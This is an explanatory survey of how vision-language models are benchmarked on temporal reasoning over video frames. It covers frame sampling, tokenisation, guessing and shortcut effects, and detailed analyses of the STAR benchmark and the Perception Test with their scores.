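# Temporal reasoning over image sequences in vision-language models: tests of action localisation, prediction and ordering

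## What the tests ask and how a model receives a video

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about recordings. Software selects a series of still pictures, called frames, from a video and passes them to the model. Temporal reasoning over these frames means working out when events happened and in what order, such as when a person picked up a cup or whether a light went on before or after a door opened.

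Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of videos and questions with known answers. The scores are hard to interpret because many questions that seem to be about time can be answered from one frame or from the wording alone.

### Localisation, prediction and ordering

In a hypothetical 30-second video, a woman takes a carton of milk from the fridge, pours some into a pan from second 12 to second 14, turns on the hob at second 14.5, and puts the carton back in the fridge at about second 20.

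Localisation means identifying when an action happens in a video, as in "When does she pour the milk?" Some tests accept a rough answer such as "in the middle". Others require start and end times, such as 12 and 14 seconds, and grade them by temporal overlap, which is the time the predicted and true spans share divided by the total time they cover together.

Prediction, which some datasets call anticipation, is naming the action that comes after the part of the video the model saw. For example, the test-maker cuts the kitchen video at second 18, while the carton is still in the woman's hand, and asks "What will she do next?" The frames don't show the answer, so knowing what people usually do with milk cartons is a legitimate part of the skill. In localisation and ordering, the same knowledge can let a model answer without using the video. The similar question "What did she do next?", asked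 about the uncut video, is about events on screen and their order.

In an ordering task, the model says which event came first, or puts shuffled pictures, clips or sentences in chronological order. For the kitchen video, a question might be "Which came first, pouring the milk or turning on the hob?"

### Choosing the frames

Suppose the software keeps eight evenly spaced frames from the 30 seconds. They are 30 / 8 = 3.75 seconds apart, at 0, 3.75, 7.5, 11.25, 15, 18.75, 22.5 and 26.25 seconds. The pouring happens between the fourth and fifth frames. If an action is shorter than the spacing and starts at a random moment, the probability that it appears in a frame is its length divided by the spacing. That is 53% for a two-second action and 13% for a half-second one.

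The model can still work out that she poured the milk, because the fourth frame shows an empty pan and the fifth a pan of milk. But the fifth frame also shows that the hob has come on since the fourth, so the model cannot tell from the eight frames which happened first, although the full video shows the order.

*EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this situation. In one example, a lamp is off and a notebook closed in the early frames, and both have changed by the last ones. Four frames that skip the middle don't show which changed first, but four that include it do. Sampling can also produce a wrong answer that looks well supported. *TESS* (2026), a paper on choosing frames from long videos, gives an example in which a model was asked what a woman did right after placing her hands in front of her chest. The 32 chosen frames skipped her next action, which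 involved a white bottle, but included a later one with scissors, and the model answered wrongly.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, audited 300 questions from their benchmark of momentary events. The questions depended on 609 stretches of video, 87.7% of which lasted one second or less. At one frame per second, the frames held usable evidence for only 41.7% to 44.3% of the events, depending on the model, compared with 90.0% to 97.4% at eight frames per second. The benchmark selected events for their brevity, so these figures describe a hard case. Even on questions where human reviewers judged the frames at the higher rate sufficient, four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered only 21.2% to 31.6% correctly. People who watched the videos answered 84% of a sample of the benchmark's questions correctly.

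Current models usually receive many more than eight frames. Google samples one frame per second by default for its Gemini models, and warns in its developer documentation that fast action may lose detail at that rate. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model family that takes two frames per second, up to a maximum of 128 frames for most of the video training and 384 for the last stage and for testing. For longer videos, the maximum number of frames is spread evenly across the video. With 384 frames, the spacing begins to widen at three minutes and twelve seconds, and a ten-minute video gets one frame every 1.6 seconds. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose frame rate varies with the amount of motion, from 1 to 16 frames per second, and is typically 1 to 2.

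Researchers tend to sample the frames themselves when they test OpenAI's models. *RVG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of finding moments in videos, gives GPT-5.5 one frame per second for short clips. For clips longer than 80 seconds, it tiles every four frames into one picture and uses at most 50 pictures, or 200 frames.

Studies supply video differently even when they test the same model. InternVL3.5, an open-weight model, received 32 evenly spaced frames in *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, and up to 48 in *VideoNet* (2026), a test of recognising specialised actions. For a ten-minute video, 32 frames means one every 19 seconds, and 48 means one every 12.5. The way video is supplied can have a large effect on scores. When Liu and colleagues let Seed-2.0-Pro process the videos through its provider's own system, it ranked first of 34 models with 39.6%. When they supplied frames directly,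 at one per second and no more than 64, its score fell to 24.0%, while the smaller Seed-2.0-Lite rose from 31.3% to 33.1% and overtook it. Outsiders cannot see what a provider's system does with a video, so *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), a study of counting simple events in video, describes its sampling rates as those of the frames supplied and leaves open whether the systems do any undocumented processing.

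Google now also offers what it calls agentic processing, in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load and at what frame rate. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation, lists it under 1 September 2026. Google says it improves quality on long videos by about 7% and uses up to 88% fewer tokens. A score from this mode partly measures how well the model searches, so it is not directly comparable with a score from a fixed set of frames.

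### From frames to tokens

Models sample frames from a video because each frame adds to the computation. A language model processes its input as small units called tokens, so every frame has to be turned into tokens too. A separate neural network, the vision encoder, cuts the frame into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. In Qwen3-VL, a widely used open-weight family, a small connecting network then merges each block of two by two patches into a single vision token, as the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains. With patches 16 pixels wide, a frame of 448 by 448 pixels has 784 patches and becomes 196 vision tokens.

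Google lists either 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on the resolution setting. At 258, the kitchen clip takes up 7,740 tokens at one frame per second, and all 750 frames of an ordinary 25-frame-per-second recording would take up 193,500. Developers also reduce the number of tokens within each frame. Clark and colleagues pool three-by-three blocks of patches in video and two-by-two blocks in photographs, so their model represents a video frame in less detail than a photograph. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of localisation, notes that the older Qwen2.5-VL merges every two consecutive frames inside the vision encoder. At two frames per second, each merged unit covers a full second.

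Each token also carries a position encoding, one or more numbers that mark its place in the sequence. Qwen3-VL gives every vision token three numbers, for time, height and width, while Molmo2 uses one running count. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), a paper on encoders for images, video and sound, points out that a frame number does not give the clock time and changes with the sampling rate. In the kitchen video, the frame at second 15 is number 4 in the eight-frame version, number 15 at one frame per second and number 30 at two, counting from zero.

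Qwen2.5-VL instead tied the time position to elapsed time in the video. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives two reasons for dropping this scheme in Qwen3-VL. Long videos produced very large and widely scattered position numbers, which made the model worse at understanding long stretches of time, and the scheme needed costly training data sampled at many different frame rates. Qwen3-VL uses a short text timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. Molmo2 and MOSS-VL also use text timestamps.

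The language model receives the video as one sequence of tokens, in which each timestamp is written as text and followed by the vision tokens for that moment. The question usually comes after the video. A model that recognises an action such as pouring can therefore answer a localisation question by copying the nearest timestamp. It can also tell which of two frames came earlier by comparing their timestamps, without understanding the motion between them.

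### Multiple choice, chance and shortcuts

Many of these benchmarks use multiple choice. The model receives the question with a few lettered options and replies with a letter, and researchers report accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. The number means little without the chance level, the score to expect from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is

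*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*.

A score of 40% on four-option questions and a score of 60% on two-option questions both give *k* = 20%. Scores are also noisy, especially on subtasks, the question types that a benchmark scores separately. On 200 four-option questions, a pure guesser averages 50 right answers and gets between about 38 and 62 right 95% of the time, so a score of 30% on a subtask of that size is weak evidence of any ability.

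Some tests lower the chance of passing by guesswork by requiring several right answers. In *TimeBlind*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask two questions about each of two near-identical videos. Every question has two possible answers, and a model gets full credit only if all four replies are right, which happens 6.3% of the time with random guessing. Liu and colleagues repeat each multiple-choice question with the options rearranged, as many times as there are options, and count it only if the model is right every time. A model that always picks the letter A fails this test, but one that always picks the most plausible-sounding option can still pass, because rearranging the options doesn't change their wording.

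A model can answer some multiple-choice questions by picking the most plausible option, without using the video. If the question is what a woman does after taking a carton from the fridge, and the options are pouring milk into a pan, painting a wall and feeding a horse, the first is the obvious choice. When Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, replaced every frame with a blank picture, accuracy was still about 50% on the "action" questions of TempCompass, a benchmark of short videos, where chance is 29%. Guessing is much harder when the model must write its own answer. When Liu and colleagues withheld the video from six models, scores on open-ended questions fell to between 1.3% and 11.0%.

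A single frame can also be enough to answer a question. The kitchen frame at second 15 shows milk in a pan, so a model can tell from it what she poured and where. Rahman found that even ordering questions in TempCompass have this problem, because the opening frame tends to show which event came first.

Multiple-choice tests also reward guessing when the frames don't settle the answer. Feng and colleagues therefore added a third option, "unclear", and told the models to choose it unless the frames established the order. The open-weight MiniCPM-V4.7 was right on 93.9% of the inputs that established the order, but chose "unclear" on only 21.6% of those that did not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.7% and 96.9%. When open-weight models named an order without enough evidence, they were right more often than chance. The frames evidently held hints, because the same models did no better than chance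 when they saw only the descriptions of the two actions. An ordinary two-option test would have counted these guesses as temporal understanding.

### Needing the order and using it

A correct answer to a temporal question doesn't establish whether the question requires seeing the frames in the right order, or whether the model used that order. Rahman separates these two issues and shows that the usual checks, which replace the video with one frame or shuffle its frames, measure only what the question requires. "Speed" questions in TempCompass illustrate the difference between needing many frames and needing their order. Models gained 11 points on them from seeing the full video instead of a single frame, but at most 5 from seeing the frames in the right order instead of shuffled. For questions about how an object changes, the right order added 37 points.

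A model can ignore the order of events in a video and still correctly answer a question that depends on it. For example, asking whether a woman lit the hob before or after she poured the milk is fair, because the wording doesn't give away the answer. If she poured first, a model that always answers that pouring came first will be right, but it will be wrong on the next video, where the cook heats the pan before adding anything.

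Models that use frame order may differ in where they get it, since the pictures, the written timestamps and the position encodings all carry it. Rahman found that Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 had similar scores on TempCompass and gained about equally from the full video. When he reversed the frames but left the position numbers running forward, Qwen3-VL mostly described the backward events in the pictures, while Molmo2 described the forward events that the position numbers implied.

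## STAR: questions generated from annotated home videos

STAR (Situated Reasoning in Real-World Videos) contains about 60,000 multiple-choice questions on short clips of people doing everyday activities at home. Researchers still use the 2021 benchmark to compare vision-language models. Software generated the questions by applying fixed rules to records of what happens in each clip, so anyone who knows the rules can work out what a correct answer requires. Half of the questions ask about the order of events, and a smaller group asks what a person will do next.

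### From home videos to graphs

For *STAR*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) started with about 9,000 videos from Charades, an earlier collection of daily activities that people filmed at home. Charades lists the actions in each video with their start and end times. The team filtered the videos by quality, stability and length, then cut the rest into about 22,000 clips, each with several actions that follow one another or overlap.

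STAR represents each clip as a graph, with the person and objects as nodes and relations such as "on" or "to the left of" as links. Many of the relations between people and objects come from Action Genome, a dataset that adds relation labels to Charades videos. Software detected the relations between objects, and further relations were inferred from the existing ones. For example, if a person is on a chair and the chair is to the left of a table, the person is also to the left of the table.

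An action such as taking a cup from a table involves several nodes over several frames, but an ordinary link joins only two. Wu and colleagues therefore represent each action as a hyperedge, which can join any number of nodes. A clip's hypergraph is a pair *H* = (*X*, *E*), where *X* is the set of people and objects and *E* is the set of actions, each one a non-empty part of the graph. The benchmark uses 111 action labels, 28 objects and 24 relationships.

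### The four question types

Software fills question templates with items from the graphs and then corrects the articles, prepositions and tenses. *DiffGround* (2026), a paper on finding the moment in a video that answers a question, notes that the test set is not public. Outside researchers therefore often use the validation set, which has 7,098 questions about 914 videos. *Cross-modal Causal Relation Alignment for Video Question Grounding* (2025) gives the number of validation questions of each type.

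| Type | Template | Questions | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What did the person do …? | 2,398 (33.8%) | Complete actions |
| Sequence | What did the person do before/after …? | 3,586 (50.5%) | Complete actions |
| Prediction | What will the person do next with …? | 624 (8.8%) | The first quarter of the action |
| Feasibility | What is the person able to do …? | 490 (6.9%) | Little or nothing of the action in the answer |

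Interaction questions ask about something that happened in the clip, such as which object the person put down. A model can answer by detecting the action anywhere in the clip, so frame order hardly matters.

Sequence questions name one action and ask for another that came before or after it. A model is meant to answer by recognising both actions and working out which came first.

In prediction questions, the model sees only the first quarter of the clip. If someone takes eight seconds to open a cupboard and take out a plate, the model sees the first two seconds. By then the person may already have a hand on the cupboard door, and the question may name the cupboard. Some of these questions therefore test recognition of an action that has just begun more than forecasting, and none requires predicting more than a few seconds ahead.

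Feasibility questions ask what a person could do in the situation shown. One in the training set asks what else the person is able to do with a towel, and the options are to open it, put it down, throw it or take it. The official answer is "put down", presumably because the person did that next, but throwing the towel is also possible.

### One sequence question, from graph to answer

One typical sequence question, "What happened after the person took the food?", also appears in MVBench, a later benchmark that reuses some of STAR's material. The correct answer is "Ate the medicine", and the other options are "Tidied up the blanket", "Put down the cup/glass/bottle" and "Took the box".

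Suppose the graph for this clip contained three actions: putting down a cup in seconds 0 to 2, taking food in seconds 3 to 5, and eating medicine in seconds 6 to 9. The software turns the question into a program, which is a chain of small operations that runs on the graph. In simplified form, with function names chosen for readability, it would be

describe(after(actions(clip), "take food")).

The innermost operation, *actions*, returns all three actions with their times. Then *after* keeps only those that start once the person has taken the food, which leaves one, eating medicine. Finally, *describe* returns the verb and the object, and the software writes them out as "Ate the medicine". Only the second step uses the times, by comparing when actions start.

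A vision-language model tested on STAR gets neither the graph nor the program, so it has to find the actions and their order from the frames.

### Wrong options, balancing and the human check

Every question has three wrong options, each chosen by Wu and colleagues using a different rule. The "compositional" option comes from the same clip but doesn't answer the question. In the example, this would be putting down the cup, which the person did before taking the food. The "random" option comes from a different clip, and the "frequent" option is the most common answer to that kind of question.

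These rules limit how much a sequence question can test. A model that recognises every action in a clip but not their order can usually rule out the random and frequent options, because those actions don't occur in the clip. It then has to guess between the correct answer and the compositional option, so it would score about 50%, twice the chance level. A sequence score of 50% is therefore not evidence that a model understands order.

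Wu and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts in the wording. Some verbs and nouns nearly always go together in home videos, such as "grasp" and "doorknob", and a model could learn these pairs without looking at the videos. The team kept only verbs and nouns that occur in several combinations, resampled the questions to spread the answers more evenly, and evened out how often each action and object appears among the options. After these changes, a program that always chose the most common answer from the training set scored 19.5% on sequence questions and 12.9% on prediction questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

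The wording can still hint at the answer. In the example above, "ate" is the only verb in the options that goes naturally with food, so a model might choose it without seeing the video.

Three crowd workers then checked each question, and the majority vote decided. They judged 89.9% of interaction questions sound, 87.2% of sequence questions, 78.5% of prediction questions and 77.5% of feasibility questions. A question was unsound if, for example, it didn't make sense for the clip or the clip lacked the necessary information. The workers also chose an answer to each question, which matched the generated answer for 85.3% of sequence questions and 80.4% of prediction questions. Wu and colleagues kept only the questions that passed both checks.

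This check makes the answers more reliable, but it also changes what the prediction questions measure, because the remaining cases are those where the person in the video did what the workers expected. A question was more likely to fail the check if, for example, someone picked up a book and then did something unusual with it.

### The first results

Wu and colleagues trained several models on STAR and tested them on the hidden test set. Random guessing scored about 25% on all four question types. BERT, a language model given the question and options but not the video, scored 34.2% on sequence questions and 30.0% on prediction questions. Its nine-point lead over guessing on sequence questions must come from regularities in the text that remained after the balancing.

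ClipBERT, the best model with access to the video, scored 43.6% on sequence questions and 32.3% on prediction questions. It beat BERT by 9.4 points on sequence but by only 2.4 on prediction. Both scores are below the 50% that a perfect recogniser with no sense of order would get.

Progress on STAR was slow at first. *Learning Situation Hyper-Graphs for Video Question Answering* (2023) describes a model that learned to predict STAR's graphs from the video as a step towards answering the questions. One version scored 41.8% on sequence questions and 33.8% on prediction questions. On STAR-Humans, an extra set of 400 questions that people wrote freely, the model scored 52% on interaction questions and 23% on feasibility questions.

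### What the diagnostic model found

To find out why the questions were hard, Wu and colleagues built a model with four separate parts. The first detects objects, people and their relations in the frames. The second assembles these into a hypergraph and, for prediction and feasibility questions, also predicts the part of the clip withheld from the model. The third turns the question into a program, and the fourth runs the program on the hypergraph. The team could then replace any part's output with the correct annotation and measure how much the score improved.

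With correct annotations throughout, the model scored 100% on every type. That was bound to happen, since the team had generated the answer key by running the same programs on the same graphs. The scores with imperfect parts are more informative:

| Setting | Sequence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 100% | 100% |
| Model parses the question; correct graph | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Model assembles the graph; correct objects and relations | 46.3% | 43.4% |
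| Model also detects the relations | 38.7% | 38.5% |
| Model also detects the objects | 31.8% | 30.2% |
| Model does everything | 31.8% | 30.2% |

The score fell by more than half when the model had to assemble the graph itself, even though it was still given the correct objects and relations. Having to interpret the question lowered the score by almost nothing, which is unsurprising because the questions were written from templates. The difficulty was in turning a video into an accurate record of who did what and when, since comparing two start times is trivial with such a record.

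The size of each drop depends on the model components Wu and colleagues used, so it reflects the tools of 2021 as much as the questions. On sequence questions, the complete model without correct annotations did worse than BERT, which was given no video.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Clue Matters* when they gave vision-language models STAR's correct annotations as text, alongside the video and the question. For example, the entry "<2-4> person take bottle" means that a person takes a bottle in frames 2 to 4. Qwen2.5-VL improved by 22.9 points and InternVideo2.5, another open-weight model, by 21.1. The team's own model, ClueNet, reached 94.8%. With the times written out, a sequence question becomes a short reading exercise, which these models do well, but they lack a reliable record of what happens in the video.

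### Scores of recent models

*Clue Matters* also has the most useful recent comparison by question type. The table lists some of its results below those of Wu and colleagues.

| Model | Interaction | Sequence | Prediction | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.1% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| BERT, text only (2021) | 32.7% | 34.2% | 30.0% | 29.3% |
| ClipBERT (2021) | 39.8% | 43.6% | 32.3% | 31.4% |
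| Qwen3-VL | 54.4% | 59.1% | 60.3% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63.5% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 64.2% |
| InternVideo2.5 | 63.8% | 73.6% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 75.3% | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| VideoLLaMA3, trained on STAR | 68.6% | 75.6% | 71.0% | 67.7% |
| ClueNet, trained on STAR | 75.8% | 80.7% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

Prediction scores have more than doubled since ClipBERT, and the gap between sequence and prediction has narrowed from 11 points to 3 for ClueNet. Some of the smaller differences between models mean little. The validation set has only 624 prediction questions, so a score near 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, and GPT-4o and VideoLLaMA3 are effectively tied. *Clue Matters* attributes ClueNet's 1.3-point deficit against InternVideo2.5 on feasibility questions to their need for common sense, but the deficit amounts to about six of the 490 questions.

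Qwen3-VL is newer than Qwen2.5-VL but scored 14 points lower on sequence questions. The gap more likely reflects a set-up that suited Qwen3-VL badly than such a large difference in ability to follow half a minute of housework. The team gave the open-weight models at most 16 frames, or one every 1.9 seconds for a 30-second video. That should be enough for most of STAR's actions, but models differ in how they handle sparse frames and respond to a particular prompt.

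Training on STAR also helps. ClueNet, a version of VideoLLaMA3, writes a list of clues in the format described above, filters them and then answers. It learned to write clues from STAR's own annotations, which are also the source of the questions, so part of its lead may come from learning the benchmark's vocabulary and patterns. The approach is also fragile when the clues contain errors. After a first stage of training, in which it learned to answer from correct clues, ClueNet scored 70.8% overall, slightly below the 72.1% from ordinary training. It reached 75.1% only after a second stage, in which it trained on its own error-prone clues.

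Overall scores from different years are also not always directly comparable, because papers weight the question types differently. Wu and colleagues gave the four types equal weight, so ClipBERT scores 36.8%. *Clue Matters* counts every question equally, so sequence questions make up about half of the total. Weighting the same ClipBERT results by each type's share of the validation set would give 40.5%.

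The table includes no flagship models from late 2026, and other results suggest that those would do better. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions about clips from Charades and from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos. On questions that the video settles, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra answered 97.7% correctly and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 96.7%, without multiple-choice options. The questions don't specifically test the order of events, so these scores can't be converted into STAR sequence scores. They do suggest that recognising what happens in a home video is no longer a serious obstacle for the best models.

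### What a high sequence score shows

A sequence score well above 50% is evidence that a model does more than recognise which actions occur. The guessing formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much more. If a model can always narrow the options to two, then *k*, the share of questions it answers without guessing, is about 51% for GPT-4o and 61% for ClueNet.

But *k* covers every way of knowing the answer, including common sense as well as order. For example, people usually open a cupboard before they take something out of it. BERT's 34.2% is a poor guide to how much common sense helps today, because current language models have learned much more about how people behave. The right comparison for GPT-4o is GPT-4o without the video. Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Addressing Blind Guessing*, that some models favour particular answer positions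 on STAR and other benchmarks, regardless of what the options contain.

The clip boundaries may also help models guess the answers, because Wu and colleagues chose them according to the actions involved and the logic of the question. If a clip for an "after" question tends to end with the action in the answer, a model could do well by describing the last few frames. Ruling this out would require testing models on clips with extra footage at both ends.

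Loginova and colleagues gave SeViLA, an older model that selects frames before it answers, only the frames that STAR's annotations mark as containing the answer. Its accuracy on STAR fell. A model that relies on those frames should do at least as well without the others, so SeViLA was probably using something else in the clip, although the unusually short input may also have lowered its accuracy.

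A system can also answer correctly without finding the right moment. *Cross-modal Causal Relation Alignment for Video Question Grounding* compares two systems that return both an answer and the stretch of video that supports it. On sequence questions, the paper's own system was 1.6 points less accurate than the other. It was 2.7 points ahead when an answer counted only if the system also pointed to the right part of the video. Ranking the two by accuracy on STAR would therefore mislead a reader who cares about when events happened.

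### What a high prediction score shows

A high prediction score shows that a model can pick the most likely of four continuations after seeing the start of the action. This is easier than predicting what someone will do, because the question often names the object, the options contain the answer, and the human check removed many of the surprising cases.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 300 of STAR's prediction questions without the answer options. It declined to answer 79.3% of them and guessed one (0.3%) correctly. After they trained it to guess from visible clues, it guessed 24.3% correctly.

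The first figure reflects the model's caution more than its ability to predict. On the team's own questions, when the answer was out of sight but visible clues narrowed it down, the same model gave a suitable answer 79.2% of the time if the prompt simply asked for one. The 24.3% is a better measure of prediction, since by then the model was willing to guess. It is still far below the 60% to 78% that models in the table reached when given options. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because an open question about the future can have several reasonable answers and STAR's key contains only one. The rest comes from the help a model gets from seeing the correct answer in a list of four.

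## The Perception Test: questions about videos filmed for the purpose

STAR's questions are about home videos that already existed, so nobody could film a scene again with its events in a different order. For the Perception Test, researchers at Google DeepMind chose the abilities to test, wrote short scenes that require them, and had people film each scene in several versions. They presented the benchmark in 2022 and have run a yearly competition on it since 2023. The best score in the competition has risen from 71.5% to 91.4%.

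### Scripts and variations

*Perception Test* (Pătrăucean, Smaira et al., 2023) describes 37 scripts, each with two to five variations. Each script sets out the scene, the actions and the camera position. About 100 people from around the world filmed the scripts, mostly on a table at home, and at least a dozen of them filmed each variation. They made 11,609 videos, averaging 23 seconds each. The participants chose their own objects and sometimes the order of the actions, so two videos of the same variation can look quite different.

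Some scripts contain traps for models that recognise an activity and fill in the usual steps. In the tea-making videos, the person may do something irrelevant, such as clap their hands or hit the kettle with a spoon. In other versions, the person makes tea normally but pours from an empty kettle.

Because the scripts are filmed in variations, the same question, with the same options, can have different answers for different videos. In one script, a person moves a large object in front of a small one, and in some versions also moves the small object while it is hidden. The question is whether the small object moved. A hint in the wording would point to the same option for every video, so it would be wrong for some.

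The team wrote 132 distinct questions, and crowd workers answered them for each video, with the majority answer taken as correct. This produced 38,060 question-video pairs, each with three options. Many of the wrong options are correct answers for other videos of the same script, which makes them plausible.

However, the variations don't make every answer equally common. Many questions have only two sensible answers, and the team added "I don't know" as a third option, which is almost never correct. One such question is whether the camera is moving or static. Only about 15% of the videos have a moving camera, so if the question were asked about all of them, a model that always chose "static" would be right about 85% of the time.

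To measure this effect, Pătrăucean and colleagues built a frequency baseline, which ignores the video and picks the most common answer to the same question in the training set. It scored 55.1% with all the training answers and 51.0% with eight examples per question, compared with 33.3% for random guessing, so a model trained on the benchmark can score well above chance without using the video.

### What the questions about time require

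Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring perception in AI models*, list ordering events, counting over time and detecting changes in a scene among the skills they wanted to test. The multiple-choice questions vary widely in how much they depend on memory and event order. A separate competition track scores the start and end times a system gives each action. MVBench takes four of its subtasks from the Perception Test's videos.

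The cups game needs the most temporal reasoning. A person hides a small object under one of several cups and shuffles them, and the model has to say where the object ends up, as seen from the person's side. Suppose the object starts under the left of three identical cups. Swapping the left and middle cups and then the middle and right cups moves it to the right, but the same swaps in the opposite order move it to the middle. The model has to see every swap in sequence and update the object's position each time. If a swap falls between two frames, the model cannot recover it, because the cups look the same before and after. Of the 598 cups-game videos, 483 have identical cups. Another 113 have transparent cups, for which the last frame may be enough.

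In another script, a person puts objects into a backpack one by one, and the model has to list them in order. The last frame shows only the backpack, so the model must recognise each object as it goes in. This is easier than the cups game, because a mistake about one object doesn't affect the others. If the frames have timestamps, the model can note when each object appears and sort the list by time.

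Counting questions require a model to separate one event from the next. *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (Mitts, 2025) reprints the question "How many times did the person launch objects on the table?", with the options 2, 9 and 4. The count would be the same if the launches happened in a different order. Frame order does matter when the model counts how many times a person switches a lamp on or off. Two bright frames followed by two dark ones show one change, but the same four frames in alternation show three.

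Some questions seem to be about order but need only one well-chosen frame. An example is "What was the order of the letters on the table before shuffling?", with the options "fdacbe", "abcdef" (correct) and "dacbef". Any clear frame from before the shuffle shows the answer, but a model that relies on the end of the video will get it wrong. The correct answer is also alphabetical, so a model might guess it without the video.

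In videos that test change detection, the camera films a table, turns away for a few seconds and turns back, and the model has to identify what changed. This requires at least two frames, one from each view. The model has to retain enough of the first view to compare it with the second. It also has to identify which view came first, because an object that appeared in one order would have disappeared in the other.

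In the stability questions, a person stacks objects, the video stops before the outcome is visible, and the model has to predict whether the pile will hold. Most of the useful evidence is in the last frames, so the questions test intuitive physics and require little memory. Unlike STAR's prediction questions, they don't depend on guessing what a person intends to do. The videos in the hidden test set are already cut, but testers have to cut the public validation videos themselves at a frame number the team supplies, or the model will see the answer.

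For one counterfactual question, the model is shown a person writing letters on paper and has to say what the order would have been if the person had written them in reverse. If the letters run from left to right, a model can read them from the final frame and reverse the list. The question is therefore a good check on whether a model answers what it was asked, but a weak test of imagining events happening differently.

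### Seven questions about prediction

Pătrăucean and colleagues assign each question to one of four types of reasoning.

| Type of reasoning | Distinct questions | Question-video pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 106 | 31,536 |
| Explanatory | 14 | 4,513 |
| Predictive | 7 | 1,278 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 733 |

The usual formula gives a prediction score based on 1,278 pairs a margin of error below three points, but this overstates the score's precision because the pairs repeat seven questions across a handful of filmed situations. If each question applied to the same number of videos, a model that improved from 50% to 100% at judging whether a pile will fall would raise its prediction score by seven points, even if it got no better at any other kind of prediction. A similar improvement on one of the five counterfactual questions would raise the counterfactual score by ten points.

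The large number of videos reduces the effect of any one unusual kitchen or badly lit table. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can answer these questions in many homes, but weak evidence about prediction or counterfactual reasoning in general. Pătrăucean and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance among tasks and say they want to add more counterfactual and memory tasks.

### People and models in 2023

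To measure human performance, Pătrăucean and colleagues took 126 of the questions and picked one video at random for each. They recruited 30 people who had no training and had not worked on the annotations. Each person answered 42 questions, so every question received ten answers. The average accuracy was 91.4%, and the median time for all 42 questions was 30 minutes, or about 43 seconds per question. Participants' mistakes included misjudging whether a pile would hold and missing small details early in a video. Because each question was tested on only one video, the human score for prediction is based on at most seven clips.

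SeViLA scored highest among the models without extra training, at 46.2%. It selects four of 32 frames to answer from, which is too few to follow a series of swaps in the cups game. Flamingo, DeepMind's own model, received up to 30 frames at one per second. After eight solved examples of each question, its three versions scored between 44.4% and 45.8%, below the 51.0% that the frequency baseline scored from the same number of examples.

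That comparison is fair to Flamingo because the baseline had the same number of examples. SeViLA had no examples, so it should be compared with random guessing, which it beat by 13 points. After the team trained it on the benchmark's training videos, SeViLA reached 62.0%, seven points above the frequency baseline that used all the training answers. Most of this improvement was on questions about recognising objects and actions.

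On a few skills, including counterfactual reasoning and judging collisions, the models did worse than random guessing. Flamingo often answered the question about reversed letters by giving the order in which the person wrote them. A model that tends to choose whatever is visible will score below chance when the wrong options include the visible order.

### Four years of competition scores

The competitions use the hidden test set, which has 11,528 of the original questions. The organisers added 1,842 harder ones in 2025.

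| Competition | Original questions | Questions added in 2025 | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.5% | – | SeViLA with larger components, trained on the benchmark |
| 2024 | 76.5% | – | Qwen2-VL, trained on the benchmark |
| 2025 | 83.7% | 65.4% | Seed 1.6 Vision, with Qwen-VL-Max as a fallback |
| 2026 | 92.2% | 86.2% | Combination of three models, one trained on the benchmark |

The frequency baseline scores 55.2% on this test set. The 2023 winner closed 36% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and the 2026 winner closed 83%. *Perception Test 2023* (Heyward, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2023 winner barely beat the baseline on memory and physics questions. *Perception Test 2024* (Heyward, Carreira and colleagues, 2024) reports that the clearest gain a year later was on predictive questions. The seven-question problem applies to that gain too.

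*Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) describes the added questions, which have five options and no training examples. Of these, 676 test the order of actions. In the published example, "Which option contains the correct sequence of actions performed in this video?", four of the options are lists of four actions, such as opening something, putting something into something, closing something and putting something into something again. The fifth is "None of the other options". Recognising which actions occur isn't enough, because two of the lists contain the same actions in a different order. But each list has a different pair of first and last actions, so a model that sees only the beginning and end of the video can find the matching list. It would need the middle only to rule out the fifth option.

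In another 269 questions, the model must find a moment when the person pretends to do something or does it wrongly. Coloured bars at the top of the frames mark several stretches of the video, and the model answers with a colour, so it does not have to state times in seconds.

The 2026 winner scored six points lower on the added questions than on the original ones, but the difference may come entirely from guessing. Its 86.2% on the added questions covers 83% of the distance from the 20% expected by chance on five options to 100%. Its score on the original questions covers the same share of the distance from the frequency baseline to a perfect score.

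The 2026 winner scored 91.4% across all 13,370 questions. Kitashov, Carreira and colleagues (2026) report in *Perception Test 2026* that its three models scored between 78% and 83% individually, so combining them added at least eight points. The runner-up scored 91.0% with a single model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, and no training on the benchmark, which makes it unlikely that the top scores depend on having learned the most common answers. The model received one or two frames per second, and the team prompted it to write down the evidence before comparing the options. Another team reached 89.6% with Qwen3.8-Max, also without training on the benchmark.

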